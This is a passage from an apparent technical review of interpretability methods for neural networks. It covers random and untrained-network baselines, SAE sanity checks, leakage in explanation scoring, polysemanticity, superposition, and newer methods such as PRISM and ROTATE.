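Matching the covariance can set the baseline too high in models where a few dimensions have enormous activations. Those dimensions dominate $\hat\Sigma$, so nearly all the random directions point the same way. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that the 95th percentile of a cosine-similarity baseline was 0.995 in a Qwen model and 0.90 in a Llama model, compared with 0.26 in OLMo-3. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so no real direction could score much above 0.995,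 and the test would reject good units along with bad ones. The main remedy is to rescale every dimension by its standard deviation first. These experiments didn't test English explanations, but an explanation baseline that draws directions this way would have the same problem.

### Token-lookup tables

A token-lookup table predicts a unit's activation from the current token alone. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) builds one for each neuron by storing the highest activation seen on each token, or 0 if the token never appeared. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the version Bills and colleagues used stores the average instead.

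For the imaginary "don't stop" neuron, a table of maximums lists 8 for "stop", so it wrongly predicts 8 in "The bus will stop here". An explanation that mentions "don't" and "won't" should beat it. Bills and colleagues found many of their more interesting neurons, including some for similes, by comparing neurons with token baselines. *Neuron to Graph* also uses a stricter table that stores each token together with the five before it. This table makes few false predictions but can't match a context it hasn't stored.

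Many units are nearly lookup tables. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), the most common type of neuron activates on one word or part of a word, and these neurons are mostly in the first two layers. The effect also appears in later layers and larger models. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) added a lookup table to SAEs for Pythia-1.4B. Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction increases the model's loss, and at layer 12 the table reduced this increase from 0.076 to 0.045.

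A lookup table is most informative when it succeeds and the English explanation fails, because the table is also a description whose length we can measure. Naming one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens takes about 15.6 bits, and choosing one of 11 activation levels takes about 3.5. A table with 20 entries therefore takes about 380 bits, not much more than a typical explanation. If that table scores 0.8 and the explanation scores 0.2, the explainer missed a short description. If the table needs 2,000 entries to reach 0.8, it takes about 38,000 bits, and the unit may just respond to a long list of tokens. If a full table scores badly, the unit depends on context, and its description could still be short.

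### Untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- *Trained*: the ordinary model.
- *Step 0*: the model before its first training step.
- *Re-randomised*: a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each matrix.
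- *Re-randomised except embeddings*: the same, but with the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.
- *Control*: the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 features from each SAE, then scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. They used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the scorer separated right examples from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. Detection gave similar results.

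In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. Earlier work at Anthropic also found that explanation scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. With 100 features per SAE, the comparison could also miss small differences.

Explanation scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. On Pythia-1B, much smaller SAEs with only four active features reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their features got similar scores.

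The features themselves did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the total activation in the feature's strongest examples. A feature that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on 16 tokens has an entropy of 4 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise, which suggests that their features mostly respond to one token or a few.

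In random networks, the more tokens a feature activated on, the worse its explanation tended to score. Only the trained network had features that activated on many different tokens and still had good explanations. That combination is a better sign of learning than the average score.

Some features of random networks also got very poor explanations despite looking simple. One feature's three strongest examples contain "lat", in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but the explainer described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". Another feature activated on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation was about people or entities with authority. Both features seem to have one-token descriptions that the explainer missed, even though neither network had learned anything in the layers that produced the features.

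### Nothing learned and nothing describable

Heap and colleagues propose two reasons why an untrained network would have features that people can describe, and the difference between them matters for interpreting low scores.

One possibility is that the input already has the structure that SAEs look for and random weights preserve it. Suppose an input vector combines a few active concepts,

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon,$$

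where $z$ lists the strengths of all the concepts, nearly all of them zero, each column of $D$ is a concept's direction, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, so the same concepts are active on the same tokens. A real network also applies nonlinear functions. Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse inputs into two dimensions and passed them through a small random nonlinear network. The structure was still visible in the output.

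The other possibility is that random networks make activations look sparser than their inputs. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with pure noise. An SAE needed much less activity to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. The gap was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network. Standard word vectors also became sparser after passing through a random network. Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more in transformers.

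The control suggests that explanation scores reflect structure inherited from the inputs. It runs noise through an intact network, so any sparsity the network creates should remain, yet the features score near chance. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't seem to make a feature describable. This isn't conclusive, because the control uses trained weights, and the other possible cause is sparsity created by random weights.

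A network that has learned nothing can therefore still have features that can be described. In an untrained network with fixed embeddings, the word "papers" starts as the same vector every time, so a feature can respond to it reliably. The explanation "the word 'papers'" is then correct and its high score is justified, but the score doesn't show that training produced the feature.

The control is a much better model of an indescribable unit. Its inputs have no connection to the words in the text, so no description of the text could predict what its features do, except through token position. Even the best possible explanations of these features would therefore score close to chance, and the explanations tested did.

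Random networks can have many high-scoring features, so a low score in a trained network does not mean that the unit is "no better than random". Training may have replaced a feature for one word with a more abstract one that is harder to describe but more interesting.

### SAEs with random parts

An SAE can also fail to find the right features when they exist. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. They then measured how closely the best-matching SAE direction pointed along each true one, and how much of the variance the SAE explained:

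$$\text{Explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert^2}.$$

In a realistic setting, where some features were active once in about 16 samples and others once in 300,000, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but another type, BatchTopK, found a close match for only three of the 3,200 features.

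Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units. A feature that blends several true features may be hard to describe even when each true feature has a short description.

Real networks have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that couldn't learn properly. An SAE's *encoder* determines when each feature activates, and its *decoder* contains the direction each feature adds to the reconstruction. One baseline had a fixed random decoder, and another had a random encoder. A third, the *soft-frozen decoder*, started with random directions and had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

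The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2b. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing measures how well swapping features changes one fact, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts unchanged.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
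| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The explanation scores were even closer. GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features and used them to predict which of 100 passages activated each feature. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs seems too strong. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all the measures. Across their three test sites, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

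The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of its permitted directions including any particular true one is below $10^{-315}$. But a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training can align a vector with a useful direction far better than chance would. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the reachable similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31, yet probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and causal editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

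An explanation describes when a feature activates, which depends mainly on the encoder. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so their features can learn to activate on meaningful text. The frozen encoder is therefore the relevant comparison for explanations. It did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, but that is still a lot for essentially random directions with a learned threshold. This makes a score of 0.7 weak evidence that an individual feature is special.

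These experiments also complicate the objection that plain random directions are too weak a baseline, because the more realistic baseline was not always stronger. Matching the covariance of the activations raised the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 but lowered the frozen encoder's from 0.48 to 0.11. It therefore makes sense to try both baselines.

### Rules that ignore the explanation

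A trained network and a good SAE don't help if the test reveals its own answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found that the number of highlighted words reveals the answers in the fuzzing examples on Neuronpedia.

When a passage activates the feature, Neuronpedia's software highlights the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In passages that don't activate it, the software highlights a fixed number of tokens, based on how many are active at all in the activating passages. That count includes tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating passages usually have more highlights, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

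On 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counts highlights got a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong examples) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. The rule requires knowing in advance how many highlights the wrong examples have. A version that estimates this from the test itself got 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On a small set of newer results for Gemma 2 2b, that version's advantage was too uncertain to confirm.

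Simulation data can contain similar clues. In most of Neuronpedia's stored examples for GPT-2 small, the strongest activation is on the middle token of 17. Predicting 1 there and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL, each neuron's five strongest excerpts come first in the file. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 in the rest gives an average of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using its explanations. Knowing which excerpts are strong is therefore enough to beat GPT-4's average, even with no information about their tokens. This isn't evidence that GPT-4's scores were inflated, because it never saw the order of the file.

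Language models do not necessarily use these clues. When the study equalised the number of highlights, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, about the same as guessing, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 from its original 0.861. So this scorer was not relying on the number of highlights, and the study found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong.

The most direct check is to give the scorer another feature's explanation. On new text without the position clue, a commercial model called Jev got an average simulation score of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.194 and 0.019.

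This comparison is most useful for low scores. Nearly all of the 0.194 score depends on having the right explanation, so the explanations contain real information even though the score is low. If real and shuffled explanations score the same, the explanation contributes nothing that this scorer can use, though a different explanation or scorer might still work. The study recommends reporting the best explanation-free rule beside every score.

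### Dead salmon and explicit alternatives

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many locations in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some of them appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods find plausible explanations in random networks.

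The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate from limited data and test it against a specific alternative. To test whether training matters, for example, researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's score and $T^{(b)}$ is the score of copy $b$, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

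If none of 20 random copies reaches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three do, $\hat p$ is 4/21, or about 0.19.

The paper demonstrates this with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than on 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than on the randomised copies only at the middle layers. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the tokens.

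The baseline has to fit the claim being tested. In a test on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained layers did significantly better than random ones by the end of the network. A comparison with guessing would have wrongly credited the later layers with information the embeddings already contain. Other baselines include randomising one block, rotating the activations, shuffling labels or using a partly trained network.

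The paper also separates *estimation error*, which comes from limited data and choices such as the random seed, from *misspecification*, which it defines as the smallest average error that any explanation in the allowed set can achieve. Misspecification is close to what the attainable score measures, but it is high when $A(\ell)$ is low.

The paper argues that better methods won't remove the need for new statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical. This seems right, although the paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses. An interesting feature should not be discarded before anyone has tried a second explanation.

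But a test against random networks can't establish that a unit is indescribable. A large p-value means only that the score is unremarkable compared with the random copies, which may have short descriptions themselves. To argue that a unit has no short description, the natural alternative is a set of units that do have one. We can turn the formula around and count how many planted functions score as low as the real unit:

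$$\hat p_{\text{low}} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_{\text{planted}}^{(b)} \le T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a unit scores 0.3, and only three of 99 planted functions with 300-bit descriptions score that low. Then $\hat p_{\text{low}}$ is 0.04, which is some evidence that the unit isn't like those functions. It could still have a 300-bit description of a kind that nobody planted.

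## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Most planted functions follow a single rule, but many units in trained networks seem to follow several. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a unit *polysemantic*, and a unit that responds to only one thing *monosemantic*.

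A one-line explanation of a polysemantic unit can be true and still score badly. Suppose a unit responds equally to $k$ things that are equally common and independent of each other. An explanation that correctly names $m$ of them has a correlation of $\sqrt{m/k}$ with the unit's activation. Naming one of four gives 0.5, and naming one of 44 gives 0.15. Bills and colleagues got an average of about 0.15 for the neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL. This doesn't mean that those neurons have 44 meanings each, because a wrong description of a neuron with only one meaning can get the same score.

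### Four units that look alike

A unit's strongest examples can look like a jumble for at least four reasons.

| What the unit responds to | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| One thing that the explainer hasn't recognised | Vertical rails, explained as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" | A single description predicts the known examples and also new ones that the list leaves out |
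| A family of related things | Times of day, durations and other measures of time | One broad phrase predicts most activations with few false alarms |
| A short list of unrelated things | Cat faces and car fronts | Each item predicts activations that the others miss, and after a few items nothing is left to predict |
| A mixture with no usable list | A neuron with hundreds of weak triggers | Each added item predicts only slightly more, with no end in sight |

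It usually takes new inputs to tell whether a neuron follows one hidden rule or responds to a short list of unrelated things. For example, a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts could be described as responding to "faces, including the faces of cars". That description predicts that the neuron also responds to the faces of dogs and people. If it does, the single rule is the better description; otherwise, the list of two is.

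The inputs that activate a unit can also be related through the unit's effect on the model's output. Mu and Andreas also studied a model that judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or neither. The formula for one neuron lists "eating", "sitting" and "sleeping" in the second sentence. These verbs have no obvious connection, but the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "contradiction", and "sleeping" is one of the two words most strongly associated with that answer in the dataset. "Verbs that signal a contradiction" is a much better description than a list of activities, but an explainer given only the triggers could easily miss it.

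A mixture is the hardest of the four to establish. La Rosa and Gilpin noticed that their guaranteed search slows down on units that no formula fits well, because all the combinations of concepts score about the same. We would expect a mixture to produce such similar scores, but a unit that responds to one concept missing from the vocabulary could produce them too.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

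The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on artificial data and found that superposition lets a network store extra concepts if each is rarely present. The concepts then interfere with each other somewhat, and the network has to filter out the interference.

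Suppose a network has two neurons but must represent three concepts: Korean text, HTTP requests and academic citations. Each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. The network can represent the concepts as three directions 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, their contributions add up.

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 0.87 | 0.5 |
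| HTTP requests | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Academic citations | 0 | −1 |

To detect Korean text, the next layer can combine the two activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ and replace any negative result with zero:

$$r = \max(0,\ 0.87\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2).$$

On Korean text alone, $r$ is 1. On HTTP requests alone or academic citations alone, the sum is −0.5, so $r$ is 0. Interference appears only when a token involves more than one concept. If a token involves both Korean text and an HTTP request, $r$ is 0.5 instead of 1. But only about 1% of the tokens with any of the three concepts have more than one, so the correlation between $r$ and the presence of Korean text is 0.997. If each concept were present on half of all tokens, the correlation would be only 0.71.

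Neuron 2 is much harder to describe. Its strongest examples are a mix of Korean text and HTTP requests. The explanation "Korean text" has a correlation of 0.41 with its activation, and "Korean text or HTTP requests" raises that to 0.58. A full description must add that the neuron is strongly negative on academic citations, which an explainer given only the highest activations would miss. Yet every direction in this network can be described in two words, so the low score is due to the choice of unit. A better explainer or a longer search would not make "Korean text" a good description of neuron 2.

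A neuron that responds to three concepts can still be described with a short list. If a layer stores thousands of concepts, each neuron may help represent so many that a list would be too long to use, even though each concept is still easy to describe.

But a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. It has to predict the next token from four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and are each followed by a different token. The average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ if the neuron is on only for A and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it is on for both A and B, so training would favor the polysemantic neuron.

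Choosing a different unit doesn't help in this case, because the model has only one number, and it is the same for A and B. The correct description is "A or B". Bricken and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained language models with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

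### Longer formulas

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, its explanation can list them. Mu and Andreas did this with their logical formulas, and judged that 40 of the 128 image units they inspected responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

In their results for the unit that detects sports fields, the first two concepts added to "bullring" raised the overlap score (IoU) by about 0.035 each, and the next seven raised it by about 0.007 each. Across all the units, going from one concept to ten raised the score by an average of only 0.004 per concept.

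Mu and Andreas connect the levelling-off at about ten concepts to earlier work, which found that few neurons detect more than ten. The average IoU at that point was still only 0.099, so most of the units' behaviour was unexplained when adding concepts stopped helping. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the neurons, or concepts that the dataset doesn't label. Their curve could result from either a mixture or a short list of unlabelled things.

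A good formula also doesn't mean that the neuron is useful. In the sentence model, the better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). The neurons easiest to describe had often learned shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. In the image model, the correlation was positive (0.31).

### Several descriptions per unit

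*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies a similar idea to English descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group based on its 20 strongest excerpts.

Each description's score, adapted from *CoSy*, is the probability that text written to fit the description activates the unit more strongly than ordinary text does. A description no better than chance scores 0.5. The single descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons in the table are OpenAI's, and the others come from a method that also uses a unit's output.

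| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The jump from 0.64 to 0.85 is weaker evidence for several meanings per neuron than it seems, because taking the best of five scores raises the result even when the descriptions are wrong. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is a fairer measure of PRISM's performance, and it is still large. PRISM often finds at least one good description that a single attempt misses.

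This score doesn't measure whether the five descriptions together cover everything the neuron responds to. A description can get a perfect score while leaving out most of a unit's triggers. Oikarinen and colleagues found this problem in other tests that rely on generated examples. The missing experiment would test coverage by using all five descriptions together to predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text.

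PRISM is more helpful for telling related meanings from unrelated ones, because it also measures how similar its five descriptions of a unit are. For one GPT-2 XL neuron, it described almost every group of excerpts as "units of time". For another, it gave descriptions as different as US presidents, special occasions and personal experiences. A co-author who labelled the same excerpts without seeing PRISM's descriptions also mentioned presidents and special occasions, but listed "encryption" and "separation" where PRISM had personal experiences and recollection. This check covered six units, all labelled by one person. PRISM always sorts the excerpts into five groups, so five descriptions don't mean that a unit has five meanings.

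For SAE features, five descriptions were no better than one. This would make sense if SAE features tend to have a single meaning. The five descriptions of a feature were most alike in the Gemma SAE, which fits that explanation. But the scores for SAE features are so close to chance that the descriptions may have been poor.

### Splitting a neuron's weights

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for a neuron's separate meanings in its weights, without running any text through the model. Their method, ROTATE, starts from the neuron's weight vector $w$ and the matrix $U$ that the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each possible next token. The product $z = wU$ assigns one number to every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron deals with a single concept, a few related tokens should stand out from the rest. *Kurtosis*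 measures how much they do:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$. It is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a few values are extreme.

ROTATE turns $w$ into a new vector $v$ that has higher kurtosis but still points in a similar direction, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\bigl(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\bigr) + 1 - \cos(v, w),$$

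where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. It then masks the tokens that stood out and repeats the search, 50 times in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call each resulting vector a *vocabulary channel*.

One neuron in Gemma 2 2b has a positive activation on text about negation and minus signs, and a negative activation on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE finds separate channels for "negative" and "until", which together account for the sign of the activation.

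The best evidence that the channels are distinct comes from removing them one at a time. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel that best matched an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell almost to zero, but removing a different channel barely changed it. ROTATE also found closely matching channels from four different random starts. We would expect both results if the neuron responded to a list of separate items, at least for the part of the neuron that relates to particular words. ROTATE can't find other kinds of meaning, such as a token's position in the text.

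Not all the channels have good descriptions. Depending on the model and layer, 46–71% of the descriptions led to text that activated the neuron significantly more than neutral text did, compared with 17–25% of random descriptions. A language model given a strongly activating input and five descriptions picked the matching channel 49–60% of the time, versus 20% for guessing.

Avrahamy and colleagues then merged the channel descriptions into summaries of at most 50 words and compared them with explanations based on activating text. For 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judged which of two explanations better fitted an activating example. They report that ROTATE won two to three times as often as the alternatives. Against the strongest alternative, it won 63–69% of comparisons on moderately strong activations. On the strongest activations, it roughly tied with a simpler method that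 also uses the vocabulary.

But the judge's instructions favored lists. An explanation could win if any one of its themes fitted the example, and the judge was not supposed to penalize themes that didn't. One explanation, which lists the word "the" along with workplace interactions, strength, logins, compass directions and several other themes, won on an example about a cruise ship's dining room with "the" highlighted. A long enough list of random themes could win comparisons in the same way. The result is good evidence that ROTATE's summaries include triggers that the other explanations leave out, but it doesn't show that the summaries make fewer false predictions.

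### How SAE features divide up concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace the neuron with new units. In the example with three concepts, a successful SAE would recover the three directions, and each would get its two-word description. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

The researcher has to choose the number of features without knowing how many concepts there are. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains that an SAE with too few features has to leave concepts out or combine them. With too many, some features go unused or duplicate each other. In *feature splitting*, several narrow features in a larger SAE replace one broad feature in a smaller one. For example, one SAE for Pythia-160M has a feature for "they" and another for "he" and "she", where a single feature for third-person pronouns would also make sense. Splitting doesn't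 make features harder to describe, but it makes counting features a poor way to count concepts.

*Feature absorption* is more of a problem for explanations. It occurs when a feature for a general concept fails to activate on some specific cases because other features activate on them instead. The "sta" feature that doesn't activate on "state" fits this pattern, so it is harder to describe alone than together with its neighbour.

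*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes a related pattern, *feature sharding*, in which two features activate in different contexts but have nearly the same effect. In another SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". In a sample of text, the first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times. After prompts such as "The committee's primary", adding either feature's direction to the model's activations raised the score of "aim" as the next word by about 0.6.

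It isn't clear how common these patterns are. Among pairs of features with similar directions, 21.5% activated in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one feature's activations fell mostly within the other's. But 80% of pairs with dissimilar directions also activated in separate places, so knowing where features activate isn't enough to identify sharding or absorption.

### Hidden meanings in SAE features

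SAE features can also be polysemantic without anyone noticing. Suppose a feature responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and activates on one token in 10,000. A small random sample of text probably mentions neither, in which case testing the explanation "Socrates" on it won't reveal that the explanation omits Los Angeles.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* uses a test that guarantees a range of activations. A language model reads the explanation and ranks three examples, taken from the bottom, middle and top of the feature's activations. Random ordering would be right one time in six. The study also sorts features by *dominance*, their average share of the total activation:

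$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}.$$

A few features account for a large share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten features that activate most often, out of thousands, account for 7.8% of it.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest. The difference was small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest in some of the newer designs, such as BatchTopK, where accuracy was 61.5% in the most dominant quarter and 69.9% in the least dominant. Two of the seven designs showed no significant difference.

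The dominant features' lower accuracy might mean that they are harder for the explainer, rather than that they have more meanings. The researchers therefore also trained SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. For each feature, they found the single concept and the pair of concepts that best predicted its activation, then tested both on new data. Allowing "either of two concepts" instead of one raised the average correlation from 0.447 to 0.616 for dominant features, and from 0.273 to 0.363 for the others. The second concept added about twice as much for the dominant features, which is consistent with hidden polysemanticity.

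They also tested whether longer explanations would help. Raising the limit from 15 words to 60 increased the average explanation from 23 words to 35 and overall accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2%. The gap between dominant and other features barely changed, from 4.5 points to 4.8. If dominant features had two or three meanings that the explainer had identified but had no room to mention, the extra words should have helped them most. Perhaps the explainer didn't identify the other meanings, or there are too many to fit into 35 words.

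The evidence from larger models is mixed. Dominant features did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9b, but in only 42–50% of those for three Qwen3 models, which is no more than we would expect by chance. The gap also depends on which models write and judge the explanations, ranging from 3 to 19 percentage points on the same six SAEs. The study is fairly good evidence that some important SAE features have hidden meanings, but not that important features generally do.

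### Who decides what counts as one concept?

Whether a unit responds to one thing or several seems to depend on how we count. "They" and "he or she" are two concepts to someone studying grammatical number and one to someone studying pronouns. In another pair of SAE features, one activates on "is" in "It is set in common time" and the other on "was" in "He was promoted". We could describe the difference as one of verb form, or say that "was" belongs to a passive construction and "is" does not. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* acknowledges that a feature is monosemantic only relative to a chosen level of detail, so whether we call a unit polysemantic may depend as much on that choice as on the network.

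A good reply is to measure how much each clause of an explanation improves its predictions, which doesn't require anyone to decide what a concept is. Let $E_m$ be the best explanation with $m$ clauses and $D$ the record of activations. The net gain from the last clause, in bits, is

$$g_m = \bigl[L(D \mid E_{m-1}) - L(D \mid E_m)\bigr] - \bigl[L(E_m) - L(E_{m-1})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the amount of correction the clause removes, and the second is the amount of description it adds. One broad clause provides nearly all the possible gain when a unit responds to a family of related things, whereas a short list of unrelated things takes several clauses, each with a large gain, after which another clause adds nothing. The table shows the correlations for units with 4 and 100 equal triggers, calculated as $\sqrt{m/k}$.

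| Clauses in the explanation | Unit with 4 triggers | Unit with 100 triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

People who disagree about whether cat faces and car fronts are one concept should still get the same curve if they use the same description language and inputs. The curve does depend on the language, since the unit for vertical rails has the curve of a list only in a vocabulary without "rails". The objection is therefore right that there is no absolute number of concepts, but it doesn't follow that the difference between a short list and a mixture is a matter of taste.

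Small gains are also hard to measure. For the unit with 100 triggers, an eleventh clause raises the correlation by only 0.015, which random variation between test samples could easily hide. The test must also penalise false predictions, or every added clause will look harmless. ROTATE's comparison doesn't penalise them, and *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* leaves the effect of changing the number of descriptions to future work.

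## The changed verdict on language-model neurons, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 almost no neuron in a language model seemed to have a usable description. By the end of 2026 researchers at two companies were reporting that most neurons have one. If they are right, neurons had seemed uninterpretable largely because the tools were inadequate. But the researchers had also changed the models they studied, the way they counted neurons and the standard a description had to meet, and any of these changes could improve the results without a better explainer.

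### Two low scores

Bills and colleagues found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by their most generous measure. For GPT-2 XL, that is roughly 5,200 of 307,200 neurons, five times as many as scored 0.8 or more. The count already depended heavily on the measure in 2023, but at least 98% of neurons were uninterpretable by every measure.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had the neurons of a one-layer model rated on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The team concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding" and turned to SAEs.

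The OpenAI figure measures how well a sentence predicts a neuron's activations, while the Anthropic rating of 0 means that nobody could think of a sentence to test. Both record failed searches for a good explanation, so neither sets an upper limit on the score an explanation could reach.

### A second look at an image network

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project and later joined Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the main evidence for tangled neurons. He called the essay a working hypothesis. It begins with InceptionV1, an image classifier that was the early field's main test case.

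In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" in neurons that also detect dogs. If so, some later neuron would have to combine the dog neurons to recover "car", just as the next layer had to combine two neurons to recover one concept in the example with Korean text and HTTP requests. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination", and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

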